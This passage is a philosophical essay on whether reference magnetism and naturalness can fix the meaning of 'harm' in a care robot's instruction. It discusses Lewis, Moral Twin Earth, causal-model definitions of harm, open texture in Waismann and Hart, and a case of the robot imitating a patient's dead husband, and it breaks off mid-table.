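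In his reply, *Lewis on magnetism* (2019), Schwarz points out that the 1988 letter also refers to "joining Putnam in ignoring the difference" between interpreting thought and interpreting language. He thinks the strongest evidence against his own view is a footnote that Janssen-Lauret and MacBride do not mention, in Lewis's paper "Many, but Almost One". In the footnote, Lewis writes that some things are more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought", and that the more eligible ones win by default if we do nothing to favour a rival.

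The letters and the footnote make it hard to believe that Lewis gave naturalness no influence on what words mean. Schwarz doesn't claim otherwise. He allows that "blue" may mean blue partly because blue is a natural property, as long as naturalness influences the word's meaning through people's thoughts. The disagreement is mostly about how naturalness influences meaning.

Whether naturalness acts on words directly or through thought would matter to the company that copied its instruction from a brochure. If it acts directly, "harm" could have a precise meaning that nobody at the company has considered. If it acts through thought, the meaning depends on what people who use the word believe and expect, and those people may have different expectations about gifts of money.

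Global descriptivism also leaves the meanings of logical words unexplained, a gap that naturalness was not originally meant to fill. The swap in the three-object house kept the meanings of words such as "every" and "not" fixed, and Lewis complains that Putnam has no right to treat logical words as special. Schwarz objects that adding naturalness doesn't help, because the view still needs some account of what those words mean. In Williams's reconstruction of Lewis's measure, the language for definitions contains logical words from the start, so their meanings are maximally natural by default. Sider has proposed applying the idea of naturalness to words of every kind, including logical ones. The gap matters for Reading C, where "without her consent" depends on what "without" means.

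### Could everyone be wrong about what a word means?

If naturalness can overrule use, words could have meanings that nobody knows about. Schwarz imagines introducing "poiu" for anything that is the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration alone form a much more natural class, so the word might refer only to them. Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, discusses the possibility that "Europe" refers to a rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the region on our maps. If it did, almost everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends.

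A defender can reply that naturalness only breaks ties and never overrules speakers who know the relevant facts and have thought about the case. Chalmers argues that it is then suspicious that the verdicts based on naturalness always match those speakers' judgments. We judge that fool's gold isn't gold once we learn that it is a different substance. "Mass" seems more tightly bound to a natural quantity than "weight", and "Canberra" hardly bound to anything natural, which matches how speakers regard the three words. The simplest explanation is that speakers themselves use some words for natural kinds. "Gold" would then mean something like "the natural kind that this stuff belongs to". Chalmers calls this *weak* reference magnetism.

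Schwarz gives a similar explanation of "fish" and notes that it doesn't apply to a word like "bachelor". Nobody will discover that a man isn't a bachelor by finding that he lacks some hidden feature that typical bachelors share.

Weak magnetism seems to be the better explanation of these examples. It doesn't answer Putnam by itself, because the word "natural" in speakers' descriptions would also need a meaning. Chalmers accepts that something outside speakers' theories must connect their words to the world, and he suggests that the inferences people make with a word may be part of it. For the care company, weak magnetism turns a question about metaphysics into one about how people use "harm". A discovery about what harms have in common could correct people's judgements if they treat "harm" like "gold", but not if they treat it like "bachelor".

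Some philosophers deny that some properties are objectively more natural than others. On one sceptical view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who call green more natural than grue mistake a difference in human concerns for a difference in the world.

### Why should naturalness matter?

Shamik Dasgupta grants that natural properties exist but asks why anyone should prefer them. In Sider's account of the objection, we can define "shmatural" properties, which are related to natural ones as grue and bleen are to green and blue, and "shmeference", a relation that favours shmatural properties as reference favours natural ones. Believers in reference magnetism think that reference is the relation that matters. Dasgupta asks them to explain why without appealing to human habits, since they set out to find something more objective than those.

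Sider's answer depends on what makes a question objective. Suppose English speakers use "martini" for any alcoholic drink in a V-shaped glass, so that a drink made with apple liqueur counts as one. Whether the apple drink is a martini still doesn't seem objective, because speakers could have excluded it without changing what the word is for, and neither meaning is more natural than the other. Now suppose Mars had exactly one lithium atom. We could invent a meaning for "lithium" that excludes that atom and makes "there is lithium on Mars" false. But this meaning is much less natural, so it doesn't make the existence of lithium on Mars less objective.

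Sider uses the same test to defend the claim that scientists should look for laws stated in natural terms. We can define another sense of "should" on which they should look for laws stated in shmatural terms, but Sider thinks this sense is far less natural than ours and so does not undermine the claim.

This argument uses naturalness to defend the importance of naturalness. Sider accepts that it might not persuade Dasgupta, and aims only to show that someone who already believes in natural properties can reasonably continue to. He probably succeeds, but this is little help to an engineer deciding whether to build naturalness into a learner. The martini example may be more useful to her. If B and C would do the same job for the word "harm" and neither is more natural, then by Sider's test it isn't an objective matter whether sending the patient's money away is harm.

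### What the learner needs

None of these philosophers applies reference magnetism to a machine that learns from instructions. It is tempting to do so, because the score for interpretations has the same form as Bayes' rule with a simplicity prior. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ of a reading's posterior = log₂ P(evidence | reading) − length of the reading in bits + a constant,

where the constant is the same for every reading. Both formulas reward fit and subtract something for length. But magnetism is a claim about what makes a word mean something, and it would be just as true or false if nobody ever tried to interpret anyone. A naturalness prior is a learner's policy for guessing what a word means. The policy might work even if magnetism is false, and might fail even if it is true.

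Williams comes close to this distinction when he asks why linguists' methods should lead them to the truth about meaning. On the view he attributes to Lewis, the correct theory of a language is the one that an ideal use of those methods would select, which would explain why the methods work. The same explanation would apply to a robot that used them well. But if something else fixes meaning, we still need to explain why a preference for simple theories is a good guide to it.

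If magnetism is true, the robot's policy is reliable provided it ranks readings by the same naturalness that fixes meaning and trades naturalness against fit at roughly the same rate. A lot can depend on that rate, as in the whale example. The ranking may be even harder to get right, because there may be several kinds of naturalness. Weatherson argues that the properties we can reasonably project from observed cases to new ones are not always those that matter to fundamental physics. Colours, for example, are easy to project but play no central role in physical laws. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, ask more generally how far any single ranking of properties could do all the jobs that Lewis gave to naturalness. If no ranking does them all, an engineer could build in a respectable ranking that has nothing to do with meaning. The two robots with different languages both preferred short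 descriptions but ranked A and B in opposite orders, so they can't both be right.

The policy can work even if magnetism is false, provided the speaker and the learner share a sense of similarity. A toddler who hears "dog" for two spaniels and a terrier will probably apply it to a poodle, and won't restrict it to dogs she met before Tuesday. She is right because the adults around her group animals in much the same way, whether or not that grouping is more natural than others. Similarly, if the founder and the robot find the same cases alike, the robot's guess about a new case will tend to match the founder's judgement. It would also help to know that a speaker meant a word to name a natural kind, as Chalmers thinks people do with "gold".

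A shared sense of similarity is useful even if magnetism is true. If naturalness can override speakers' use and intentions, "harm" might mean something that the founder would reject after careful thought, just as "Europe" might mean a rectangle. A robot that followed the natural meaning would then use the word correctly but fail to do what she wanted, while a robot that shared her sense of similarity would succeed. If naturalness only settles what her use and intentions leave open, the two robots could differ only in those cases.

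Those are the cases that trouble the company with the brochure. A robot that shares its staff's sense of similarity might predict what they would say about a gift of money, if they agree at all, but it would be predicting a new decision about how to use the word. If magnetism is true and one reading is natural enough to break the tie, there is a fact about the word's meaning that the staff don't know. An engineer can test whether the robot sorts cases as the staff do, but that test won't show whether its ranking matches the naturalness that fixes meaning, because the staff's answers are evidence of how they use the word, not of what would break a tie in that use.

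## Is there one natural property for "harm" to refer to?

Reference magnetism can settle what "harm" means only if one of the properties that roughly fit the word's use is clearly more natural than the others. It is not obvious that any moral property stands out in this way. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question using the word "right", and their standard example is a planet called Moral Twin Earth.

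### Two planets and the word "right"

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced Moral Twin Earth in the early 1990s, in papers such as "Troubles on Moral Twin Earth" (1992). They adapted an older example of Putnam's, in which the inhabitants of a distant planet use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is chemically different. If a visitor from Earth says "this isn't water" and a local says "yes, it is", they aren't really disagreeing, because each uses "water" for a different substance.

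On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" to guide action much as we do. They usually try to do what they call right, and they blame people who don't. But suppose that on Earth the actions people call right after careful thought are those with the best consequences, while on Moral Twin Earth they are those that respect certain duties. Horgan and Timmons suggest that this could come from temperament, with Twin Earthlings feeling guilt more readily and sympathy less readily. If a visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise whenever that does more good, and a local denies it, this time they do seem to disagree.

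The example is an objection to moral realists who think "right" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word, just as "water" refers to whatever substance regulates the use of that word. On that theory, the two planets' words refer to different properties, so the visitor and the local should not really be disagreeing.

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson answer this in "Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem" (2016). If one moral property is natural enough, it can be the best candidate for what "right" refers to on both planets, even though people use the word differently. The simple score from the previous section, fit with use minus λ times the length of the definition, can illustrate this. Suppose λ is 1 and each planet accepts 100 sentences containing "right" (the numbers are invented).

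| Candidate meaning | True on Earth | True on Twin Earth | Length | Score on Earth | Score on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the best consequences | 90 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Respects the duties | 70 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

"Has the best consequences" scores highest on both planets, so the visitor and the local really disagree, and the Twin Earthlings are wrong about 30 of their 100 sentences. But if the definition of the duties took 20 symbols instead of 40, it would score highest on Moral Twin Earth, with 70, and the two words would mean different things.

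The explanation therefore needs one moral property to be much more natural than its rivals. Lewis's original measure gives little reason to expect this, since nobody knows whether good consequences or duties have the shorter definition in the language of physics. A defender needs another way of ranking properties, perhaps one that treats some moral properties as basic, and an argument for accepting it.

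The explanation also covers only limited differences in use. If the Twin Earthlings' use differed enough from ours, the difference would outweigh any finite advantage in naturalness, and the meanings would differ. Yet the visitor and the local would still seem to disagree, which suggests that something other than a shared referent explains at least some of these disagreements.

Tim Sundell proposes an explanation of this kind in "Disagreement, Error, and an Alternative to Reference Magnetism" (2012), and he and David Plunkett develop it in a 2013 paper. Two cooks might agree exactly how hot a chilli is but apply "spicy" at different thresholds. They can still have a real argument about whether it is spicy, because the answer affects whether they serve it to their guests. Plunkett and Sundell call this *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which speakers use a word in different senses and argue,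 usually without saying so, about how to use it. People on the two planets would have good reason to negotiate how to use "right", since both groups use it to decide what to do and whom to blame.

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) considers communities whose words play the same part in guiding action but refer to different properties. Each community might do exactly what it calls "right". If we ask which word people *ought* to follow, we are using our own "ought", and the other community would ask the question with theirs. Eklund explores the idea that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to, so two words with the same role refer to the same property. If so, the Twin Earthlings' "right" means what ours does, and naturalness isn't needed to explain why.

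Sundell's account seems to describe the care company well. Two managers who disagree about whether sending the patient's money away at her request is harm have something to argue about, because the robot must either send it or not. But their argument isn't evidence that "harm" already refers to one property they are both trying to describe. Eklund's idea also helps less with "harm" than with "right", because "harm" is less closely connected to action. A surgeon can agree that an incision harms her patient and still make it.

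### Three accounts and three cases

Moral Twin Earth concerns a single word on two planets, but philosophers who all speak English have given very different accounts of "harm". The main ones are:

- *Counterfactual comparative*: an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it.
- *Temporal*: an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she was before.
- *Non-comparative*: an event harms someone if it puts her in a bad state, such as pain, disease or death.

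Reading B is a version of the counterfactual account. The non-comparative account is similar to reading A but covers more than bodily injury. Each of the following cases is a problem for at least one account.

| Case | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot scalds the patient, who leaves the bathroom just before a faulty boiler would have scalded her equally badly | not harm | harm | harm | harm |
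| A neighbour thinks of giving her a radio but keeps it | harm | not harm | not harm | not harm |
| A painful operation saves her life | not harm | harm until she recovers | harm | not harm overall |

The counterfactual account gets the scald wrong because she would have ended up scalded anyway. Philosophers call this *preemption*. The account also implies that the neighbour harmed her, since she would have been happier with the radio. The non-comparative account gets both cases right but counts the operation as harm, although its defenders can say that the surgeon was justified in harming her.

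The temporal account looks best in this table, but it does much worse on other cases. Suppose the patient is ill and the robot throws away medicine that would have cured her. She is no worse off than yesterday, so on the temporal account the robot hasn't harmed her. A drug that slows a fatal illness may still leave her weaker at the end of the month than at the beginning, so on this account the drug may count as harmful.

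Richens and colleagues discuss a more elaborate account based on losses. A person suffers a basic harm when she loses some amount of a basic good such as health, and a higher-level harm when something prevents her from gaining such a good. This account covers the discarded medicine, but it doesn't connect the loss to its cause, so it can't distinguish a patient who dies of her disease from one who dies of her treatment. Richens and colleagues also object to the non-comparative account. If someone steals half of a lottery jackpot, the winner has arguably suffered harm, even though having half a jackpot isn't a bad state.

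Ben Bradley concludes in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) that we should replace the notion of harm, which he calls "a Frankensteinian jumble" (quoted in Beckers et al.), with better-behaved notions. He sets out seven demands on a theory of harm and argues that no existing account meets them all. For example, a theory should fit the clear cases, identify what all harms have in common without building morality into the definition, and explain why harm matters, both to the person who suffers it and in ethics. He regards preemption and the difference between harming and failing to benefit as especially serious problems for existing accounts.

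The failure of existing accounts doesn't prove that no account could succeed. People used "water" successfully long before anyone could say what water was. But Bradley's proposal would be useful to the company, whatever its philosophical merits. The company could replace "avoid harm" with separate instructions not to cause the patient pain, not to leave her worse off, and not to act on her without her consent. The company would then have to decide what the robot should do when these instructions conflict, as they do over the money.

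### Two formal definitions

Engineers can't program a robot with a list of unsolved cases, but computer scientists have proposed exact definitions of harm that handle most of them. Both definitions below use a *causal model*, a set of equations showing how each event depends on others. The equations let us calculate what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a *default action*:

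harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The expected value averages over what might have happened under the default, given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps cases where the action made the person better off from cancelling out cases where it made her worse off. Those gains count separately, as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment.

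| Treatment | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Nobody dies because of Treatment 1, but of every ten patients given Treatment 2, one dies who would have lived without it. Both treatments raise the survival rate by 0.3, which equals benefit minus harm. A system that compares only survival rates therefore ranks them equally, but one that gives harm any extra weight will choose Treatment 1, as Richens and colleagues say doctors do.

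Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility* instead, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets us change the action while holding other facts as they actually were, which solves the problem with the boiler. The boiler didn't in fact scald the patient, so we hold that fixed and take away the robot's action. She is then unhurt, so the robot's action caused the scald. Richens and colleagues get the same answer by counting only the direct effect of the robot's action on the patient and leaving out its effect on whether the boiler scalds her.

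If the default is lowered to the patient's life without the radio, then keeping the radio doesn't put her below the default and isn't harm. Beckers and colleagues also consider Veronica, who pulls Betty out of a fast river and accidentally breaks her arm. If Veronica could have rescued her without the injury and the default is coming out unhurt, Veronica harmed her. If the default is Betty's prospects in the river, Veronica didn't harm her, and Beckers and colleagues consider this default quite defensible.

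The range of alternatives also matters. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures Bob to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. They define *strict harm* by adding the condition that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob insists that it could also have alerted him and that he would have avoided both obstacles. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The definition shows what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but doesn't settle which of them has the right model.

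Each team has found cases that seem to count against the other's account of harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine and causes a rare allergic reaction. If the standard medicine is the default, the doctor took the default action and so did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the medicine harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment.

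In their own counterexample, an officer fails to rescue a soldier drowning in a river, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The definition by Beckers and colleagues lets us hold fixed that the second sniper didn't shoot, and then a rescue would have succeeded. It therefore counts the officer as having harmed the soldier, even though the officer couldn't have saved him.

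### Where does the default come from?

Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, and Beckers and colleagues say that "reasonable people can disagree" about it. Both regard this flexibility as an advantage. It helps a lawyer or doctor who already knows what she wants to compare, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that the world alone determines which property "harm" refers to.

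Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who decides not to tip his waiter. This plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. They use the same causal model and utilities for both places and change only the default.

Similarly, Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a patient Treatment 1, which clinical guidelines require, with a passing stranger who does nothing. The patient dies in both cases. The doctor's default is to give the treatment, which would have saved the patient with a probability of 0.6 if it works equally well on patients who would otherwise have died. The doctor's harm is therefore 0.6. The stranger has no duty to treat the patient, so his default is to do nothing and his harm is 0, even though he did exactly what the doctor did,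 with the same result.

Even if customs and duties are facts that a robot could learn, by counting how often diners tip or by reading the clinical guidelines, we still have to decide which customs count. What people usually do isn't always the right default. If most carers in a town stole from their patients, a carer who stole would still harm his patient. Beckers and colleagues already rely on a judgement about which customs count when they ask whether someone is entitled to expect a set of golf clubs as a present.

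The philosopher Joseph Raz defended a general version of this point. In *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, Tahzib describes Raz's view that we can't use harm to work out what rights and duties people have, because judgements about harm already depend on judgements about rights and duties. If Raz is right, the company can't explain what the robot owes the patient just by telling it to avoid harm.

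That is probably too strong for some harms. An avalanche can harm a hiker without violating any duty, and scalding the patient is harm on any default the company would consider. Norms matter most for omissions, gifts and risks the patient has agreed to. Reading B is meant to avoid relying on norms by always using inaction as the default, but then a robot that watches the patient choke on her toast hasn't harmed her, because she is no worse off than she would be under the default. A company that expects its robot to call for help needs a different default, which it gets from its view of what a carer should do.

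### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, approaches the problem from information theory and argues that nobody can specify harm completely for an AI system. The paper, which Young revised in January 2026, assumes that what really counts as harm is external to the system's specification. Call the true verdicts O and the specification S. The theorem is that

H(O) > I(O; S).

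H(O), the *entropy* of the true verdicts, measures how uncertain they are before anyone consults the specification. I(O; S), the *mutual information*, measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. So, according to the theorem, every specification leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful.

Suppose that half of all the actions open to the robot are harmful, so the verdict on a randomly chosen action has an entropy of 1 bit. The company's specification settles three-quarters of the cases and leaves the rest at fifty-fifty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits, and the specification supplies the other 0.75. In general,

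H(O) = I(O; S) + H(O | S),

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the specification. Young's inequality is therefore true exactly when H(O | S) is greater than zero, which means that the specification fails to determine at least some verdicts that have a real chance of coming up.

Whether externality guarantees this depends on what "external" means. If it means only that something outside the system determines the answer, the inequality doesn't follow. For example, a town council sets speed limits from outside a car's software, but an engineer can still copy all of them into the software. If "external" means that the specification never fully determines the answer, the inequality follows immediately, but only because the definition already assumes it. Young would need to show that harm is unlike speed limits, and the short proof sketch can't do that using information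 theory alone.

Badea and Artus argued that harm is unlike speed limits because new technology keeps creating new kinds of harm, and they may well be right. But a short rule can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. If harm were just bodily injury, a specification with that definition would determine whether each case counted as harm, even if the robot sometimes found it hard to detect an injury.

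So the theorem is about the limits of encoding harm, not about the concept. It assumes there are true verdicts for the specification to miss. If the company copied its instruction from a brochure and nothing settles whether the gift of money is harm, there is no true verdict about the gift for O to include. In the terms of the first section, Young describes underdetermination, and the result doesn't show that the word "harm" is indeterminate.

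Spizzirri makes a weaker claim that may be easier to defend. He thinks the problem is *closure*, which means fixing the specification and refusing to revise it, but he doesn't deny that people can represent values formally. If he is right, the company could do better by letting the robot ask questions as new cases arise, even if the company never finished writing its definition.

### Would naturalness choose one account?

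Someone who believes in reference magnetism could still hope that one of these accounts describes a much more natural property than the others. All of them need some notion of how well a person's life is going, which may be hard to define in terms of physics. Since they all share this difficulty, it doesn't help us choose among them.

Each account adds something fairly simple to that notion. The temporal account compares two times, and the counterfactual account compares what happened with what would have happened. The non-comparative account needs a list of bad states or something they have in common. If we had to guess, we would call the temporal account the most natural, because it needs neither a default nor a list. But on that account, the robot can throw away the patient's medicine without harming her. "Harm" could mean that only if naturalness outweighed one of the clearest things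 competent speakers say about the word. If naturalness carried less weight, their use would favour an account with a flexible default, and the choice of default would again depend on norms.

Chalmers's weak magnetism doesn't seem to help either, because people don't revise their verdicts about "harm" in response to discoveries, as they do with "gold". Philosophers usually keep the verdict that the robot harmed the patient in the bathroom and revise any theory that denies it. One exception is Neil Feit, who defends the counterfactual account in "Harming by Failing to Benefit" (2019) and accepts that failing to benefit someone can harm her. But he hasn't discovered a hidden feature of harms that would persuade the rest of us, as chemists did with gold.

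Nobody has a reliable measure of naturalness, so this argument can't prove that the accounts are equally natural. But it leaves a believer in magnetism with no reason to prefer any of them. Even if she could show that "worse off than the default" is the natural form for an account of harm, she would have only the form of reading B. The robot would still need to know whether the default is to do nothing, to follow the clinical guidelines, or to give the patient what the company thinks she is owed.

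## Can a rule's words settle cases nobody foresaw?

The company could respond to these problems by lengthening the instruction, choosing a default, defining "interests" and "consent", and adding a clause whenever someone thinks of a new difficulty. In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that this work never ends for most words about the physical world, however careful the definitions.

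### A cat that comes back to life

Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking whether it is true. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door. We check by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or it dies and comes back to life. Was it a cat with extraordinary properties, or does it belong to a new species? As Shapiro and Roberts read the example, we could know everything about the animal and how people have used "cat", and still have no answer.

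"Cat" isn't vague in everyday life, since hardly anyone hesitates over the animals that live in people's houses. Waismann contrasted such words with "pink" and "heap", which people apply inconsistently to things they meet all the time. We can repair a vague word by drawing a line, as Shapiro and Roberts do when they suggest agreeing that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Waismann described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness" (quoted in Ogleznev, 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*). Drawing a line can't repair open texture, because we don't know where the next gap will appear.

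Definitions leave gaps because they distinguish a thing only from the alternatives that the people who wrote them had in mind. In Waismann's day, the spectrum of gold was enough to distinguish it from other metals. But that didn't settle what to call a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation. We could add a clause about radiation to the definition, but there would still be other properties nobody had thought of.

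Waismann made an exception for mathematics. Nobody can check every even number to see whether it is the sum of two primes, but the definitions of "even" and "prime" already determine the answer for each one, leaving us nothing to decide even when we don't know the answer.

This argument moves quickly from cases that would leave us in doubt to cases that have no answer. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. Someone who thinks that "cat" names a natural kind can reply that biologists would find out what the creature was. Shapiro and Roberts call this the received view of such words, without endorsing or rejecting the metaphysics behind it. *Open texture clarified* (Vecht 2020) notes that philosophers disagree about which concepts have open texture, and offers three equivalent definitions.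 An exact definition clarifies the question about "harm", but we still have to find out whether "harm" meets it.

### Vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He begins with a boy learning to take off his hat in church. If his father only shows him, the boy has to guess whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether the hat must go under the seat. If his father says "every man and boy must take off his hat", the guesswork seems to disappear. The care company used both methods when it gave the robot three judged cases and a two-word instruction.

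Hart thinks the difference between the two methods is smaller than it looks. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. In a 1958 article, he called the clear cases the *core* of a rule and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), Hart was answering the legal realists, many of whom he thought were so absorbed in difficult appeals that they underestimated how often rules settle cases. In the penumbra, though, the wording helps no more than an example would. An official can only ask whether the toy car is enough like an ordinary car in relevant respects, and Hart says the answer is in effect a choice.

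Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers can't avoid such choices. They don't know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and partly for that reason their aims are not fully definite. Councillors who ban cars from a park have decided that quiet there matters more than driving through it, but not whether it matters more than a child's fun with an electric toy car, because that question never came up. Studying what they were thinking when they passed the rule therefore won't answer it. A ruling on the toy car makes their original aim more definite and settles part of what "vehicle" means in the rule.

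He applies the same reasoning to harm when he discusses the legal duty to take reasonable care. Our aim of protecting people from harm stays indeterminate, he says, until we meet particular cases and see what we would have to give up for it. But he thinks some rules, such as a ban on killing, work well when set in advance, because very few circumstances make us regard a killing differently and we can list most of them, such as self-defence. "Don't scald the patient" is like the ban on killing. "Avoid harm" is more like the requirement to charge a "fair rate", which legislatures often leave an agency to define for each industry.

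Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart and Waismann were describing different phenomena. That seems right for many of Hart's examples. Bicycles and roller skates were familiar in 1961, so they are ordinary borderline cases, not unforeseen ones. Hart's point about aims also concerns what lawmakers want, whereas Waismann was writing about concepts. One can be settled without the other, because something might clearly count as harm in English even though the company has never decided whether it wants the robot to avoid it.

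### The truck on a pedestal

Lon Fuller denies that the words settle even the core cases. In *Positivism and fidelity to law* (1958), he argues that we look for the objectives of whole provisions, not the meanings of single words. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, while other citizens think it an eyesore and cite the ban on vehicles. Fuller asks whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra, and he thinks nobody can answer without considering what the ban is for.

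Schauer thinks Fuller found a real problem but explained it badly. Fuller's example of the memorial truck is troubling only because a truck *is* a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have cited the ban on vehicles, whatever its purpose. Words must therefore carry some meaning from one context to another. This is also why Schauer can follow much of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he says he knows nothing about.

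He prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a station bans sleeping to keep out homeless people, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger is certainly asleep, whereas one could quibble about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle.

If Schauer is right, the toy car and the sleeping passenger call for different remedies. The ban on vehicles doesn't settle whether the toy car is allowed, so someone has to decide. The ban on sleeping clearly covers the passenger, but applying it would be foolish, and the question is whether an official may make an exception. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that some legal systems allow this for some rules, but that the nature of rules doesn't require it. The company would have to choose whether to let its robot make such exceptions. How far the robot should follow the company's purposes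 is a further question, which can arise even when the words are clear.

### A dead husband's voice

Now suppose that the patient's husband has died and the house is full of recordings of him. Some evenings she is distressed and asks for him. The robot can copy his voice, and when it talks to her in that voice she calms down and sleeps. In the afternoon, when her mind is clear, she knows the voice comes from the robot and says she likes it. In the evening she seems to believe he is in the next room. Nobody at the company thought about this when the company gave the instruction.

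On reading A the voice isn't harm, because it doesn't injure her body. Readings B and C are too imprecise to settle the question. On B, it depends on whether the voice leaves her worse off, and so on whether being fooled is bad for her even when it comforts her. On C, it depends on whether she has an interest in not being fooled, and on whether what she says in the afternoon covers the evening. B and C can each be made precise in several ways that give the same answers in the earlier cases but different answers about the voice. Even a founder who had carefully chosen C might not have settled whether the voice is harm.

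Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture can appear when something people took for granted stops being true, as happened with "mother". Before recording and voice copying, someone who heard her husband talking to her from the next room could be fairly sure he was there.

Being rigid lets A partly avoid the problem. Hart calls a similar habit among lawyers formalism. They pick certain features of the plain cases, treat them as necessary and sufficient, and so settle future cases "in the dark". A simplicity prior tends to favour this, because a rigid rule is often shorter than one that leaves room for later judgement. The robot gives A a probability of 73%, so it is fairly confident that the voice is harmless, but only because A leaves out everything that makes the case difficult.

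A learner with a naturalness prior would at least look for real similarities, but it would find several. Talking in the husband's voice resembles playing her an old recording of him, and it also resembles what a fraudster does on the telephone. Hart's official had to find *relevant* similarities, and relevance depends partly on what a rule is for. An electric toy car may be mechanically more like a real car than a bicycle is, but that doesn't determine how much noise park visitors should put up with for a child's sake. Shapiro and Roberts make the same point with tomatoes, which cooks group with lettuce and biologists with oranges, and neither grouping is arbitrary in the way that grue is.

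The prior could still rank the more precise readings, and one would come first. There are two accounts of what the robot would have achieved by following the top-ranked one.

On the first view, one of those readings was correct all along and the robot was trying to discover it. Reference magnetism would explain this if one reading were sufficiently more natural than the others. Epistemicism explains it differently. In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson argues that a vague word has a sharp but unknown boundary, which the overall pattern of its use fixes in a way too complicated for speakers to trace. This gives an engineer limited help, because if nobody can know exactly where the boundary lies, evidence can narrow the range of doubtful cases but can't eliminate it. Someone who accepts epistemicism about "heap" still needs a further argument to show that past use fixed a boundary for a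 kind of case nobody had encountered.

On the second account, the case has no answer until someone decides it. Ogleznev quotes Peter Ingram's view that applying an open concept to a new case requires a decision to extend the concept or exclude the case. If so, a robot that uses the husband's voice because "not harm" ranked highest has decided the case rather than learned that the voice is harmless. It has made the instruction more definite, as Hart's official does, but nobody gave it the authority to do so.

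The second account seems to fit the company with the brochure better, because no available measure of naturalness favours one account of harm and the staff have no settled practice for copied voices. The founder's case is less clear, because her views about honesty and comfort may already cover the voice, even if she has never applied them to it.

### What more evidence would do

Suppose the founder does have strong views about comforting lies. The robot finds an old email in which she says that a carer harmed a patient by saying the patient's dead sister was on the way, although the news cheered the patient up. Let B be the version of that reading on which being fooled doesn't matter, and C the version on which it is a setback. If the email has a probability of 0.95 under C and 0.05 under each of A and B, the probability of C rises from 9% to 66% and that of A falls from 73% to 28%. More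 emails like this would bring the robot closer to what she meant.

The same email from an employee of the company with the brochure, given the same probabilities, would change the numbers in the same way. A thousand such emails might let the robot predict how a staff meeting would vote on the voice. That prediction would be useful, but it would be about a decision the staff haven't made. If 70 of the 100 employees would call the voice harmful, then 0.7 is the chance that an employee picked at random would say so, not the chance that the voice is harmful.

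Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses a similar distinction from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. *Uncertainty* is a lack of information, while *equivocality* is a conflict between interpretations of the same information, which more data does not resolve. Li's conclusion that AI can't help when interpretations conflict is too strong, because a robot could notice the conflict, describe the options and ask someone with authority to choose.

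Some evidence is useful in both situations. The robot could find out whether the patient wakes up more distressed after hearing the voice, and how she reacts when she realises what happened. These facts would help the company decide, though they aren't evidence about how anyone uses the word "harm".

A posterior of 73% looks the same in both situations, so the robot needs another way to represent the possibility that the question has no answer yet.

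### Representing a missing answer

The robot could keep a set of *admissible* readings, which all give the agreed verdicts on the clear cases. It would then treat a new verdict as settled only if every reading in the set gives it. This is the central idea of supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that Kit Fine developed in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975).

| Reading | Scalding her | Pouring tea | An injection she wants | Her husband's voice |
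|---|---|---|---|---|
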